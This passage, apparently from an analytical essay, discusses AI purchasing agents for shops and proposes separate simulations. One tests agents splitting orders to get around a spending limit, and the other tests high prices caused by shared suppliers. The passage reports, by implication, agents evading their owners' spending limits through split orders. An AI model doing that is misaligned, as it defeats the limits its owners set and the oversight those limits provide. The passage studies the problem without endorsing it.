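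The two problems need different remedies. A daily limit on total spending would stop the split orders but leave prices high, and dividing the shops among several suppliers might lower prices without stopping the split orders. Simulations could test both diagnoses. One trial would keep the shops and rules the same but tell each agent to respect the purpose of the spending limit. Another would keep the agents' goals the same and vary how many shops used the same supplier. The trials should be separate because an agent that learned to respect its owner's wishes about spending might also become more cautious about prices.
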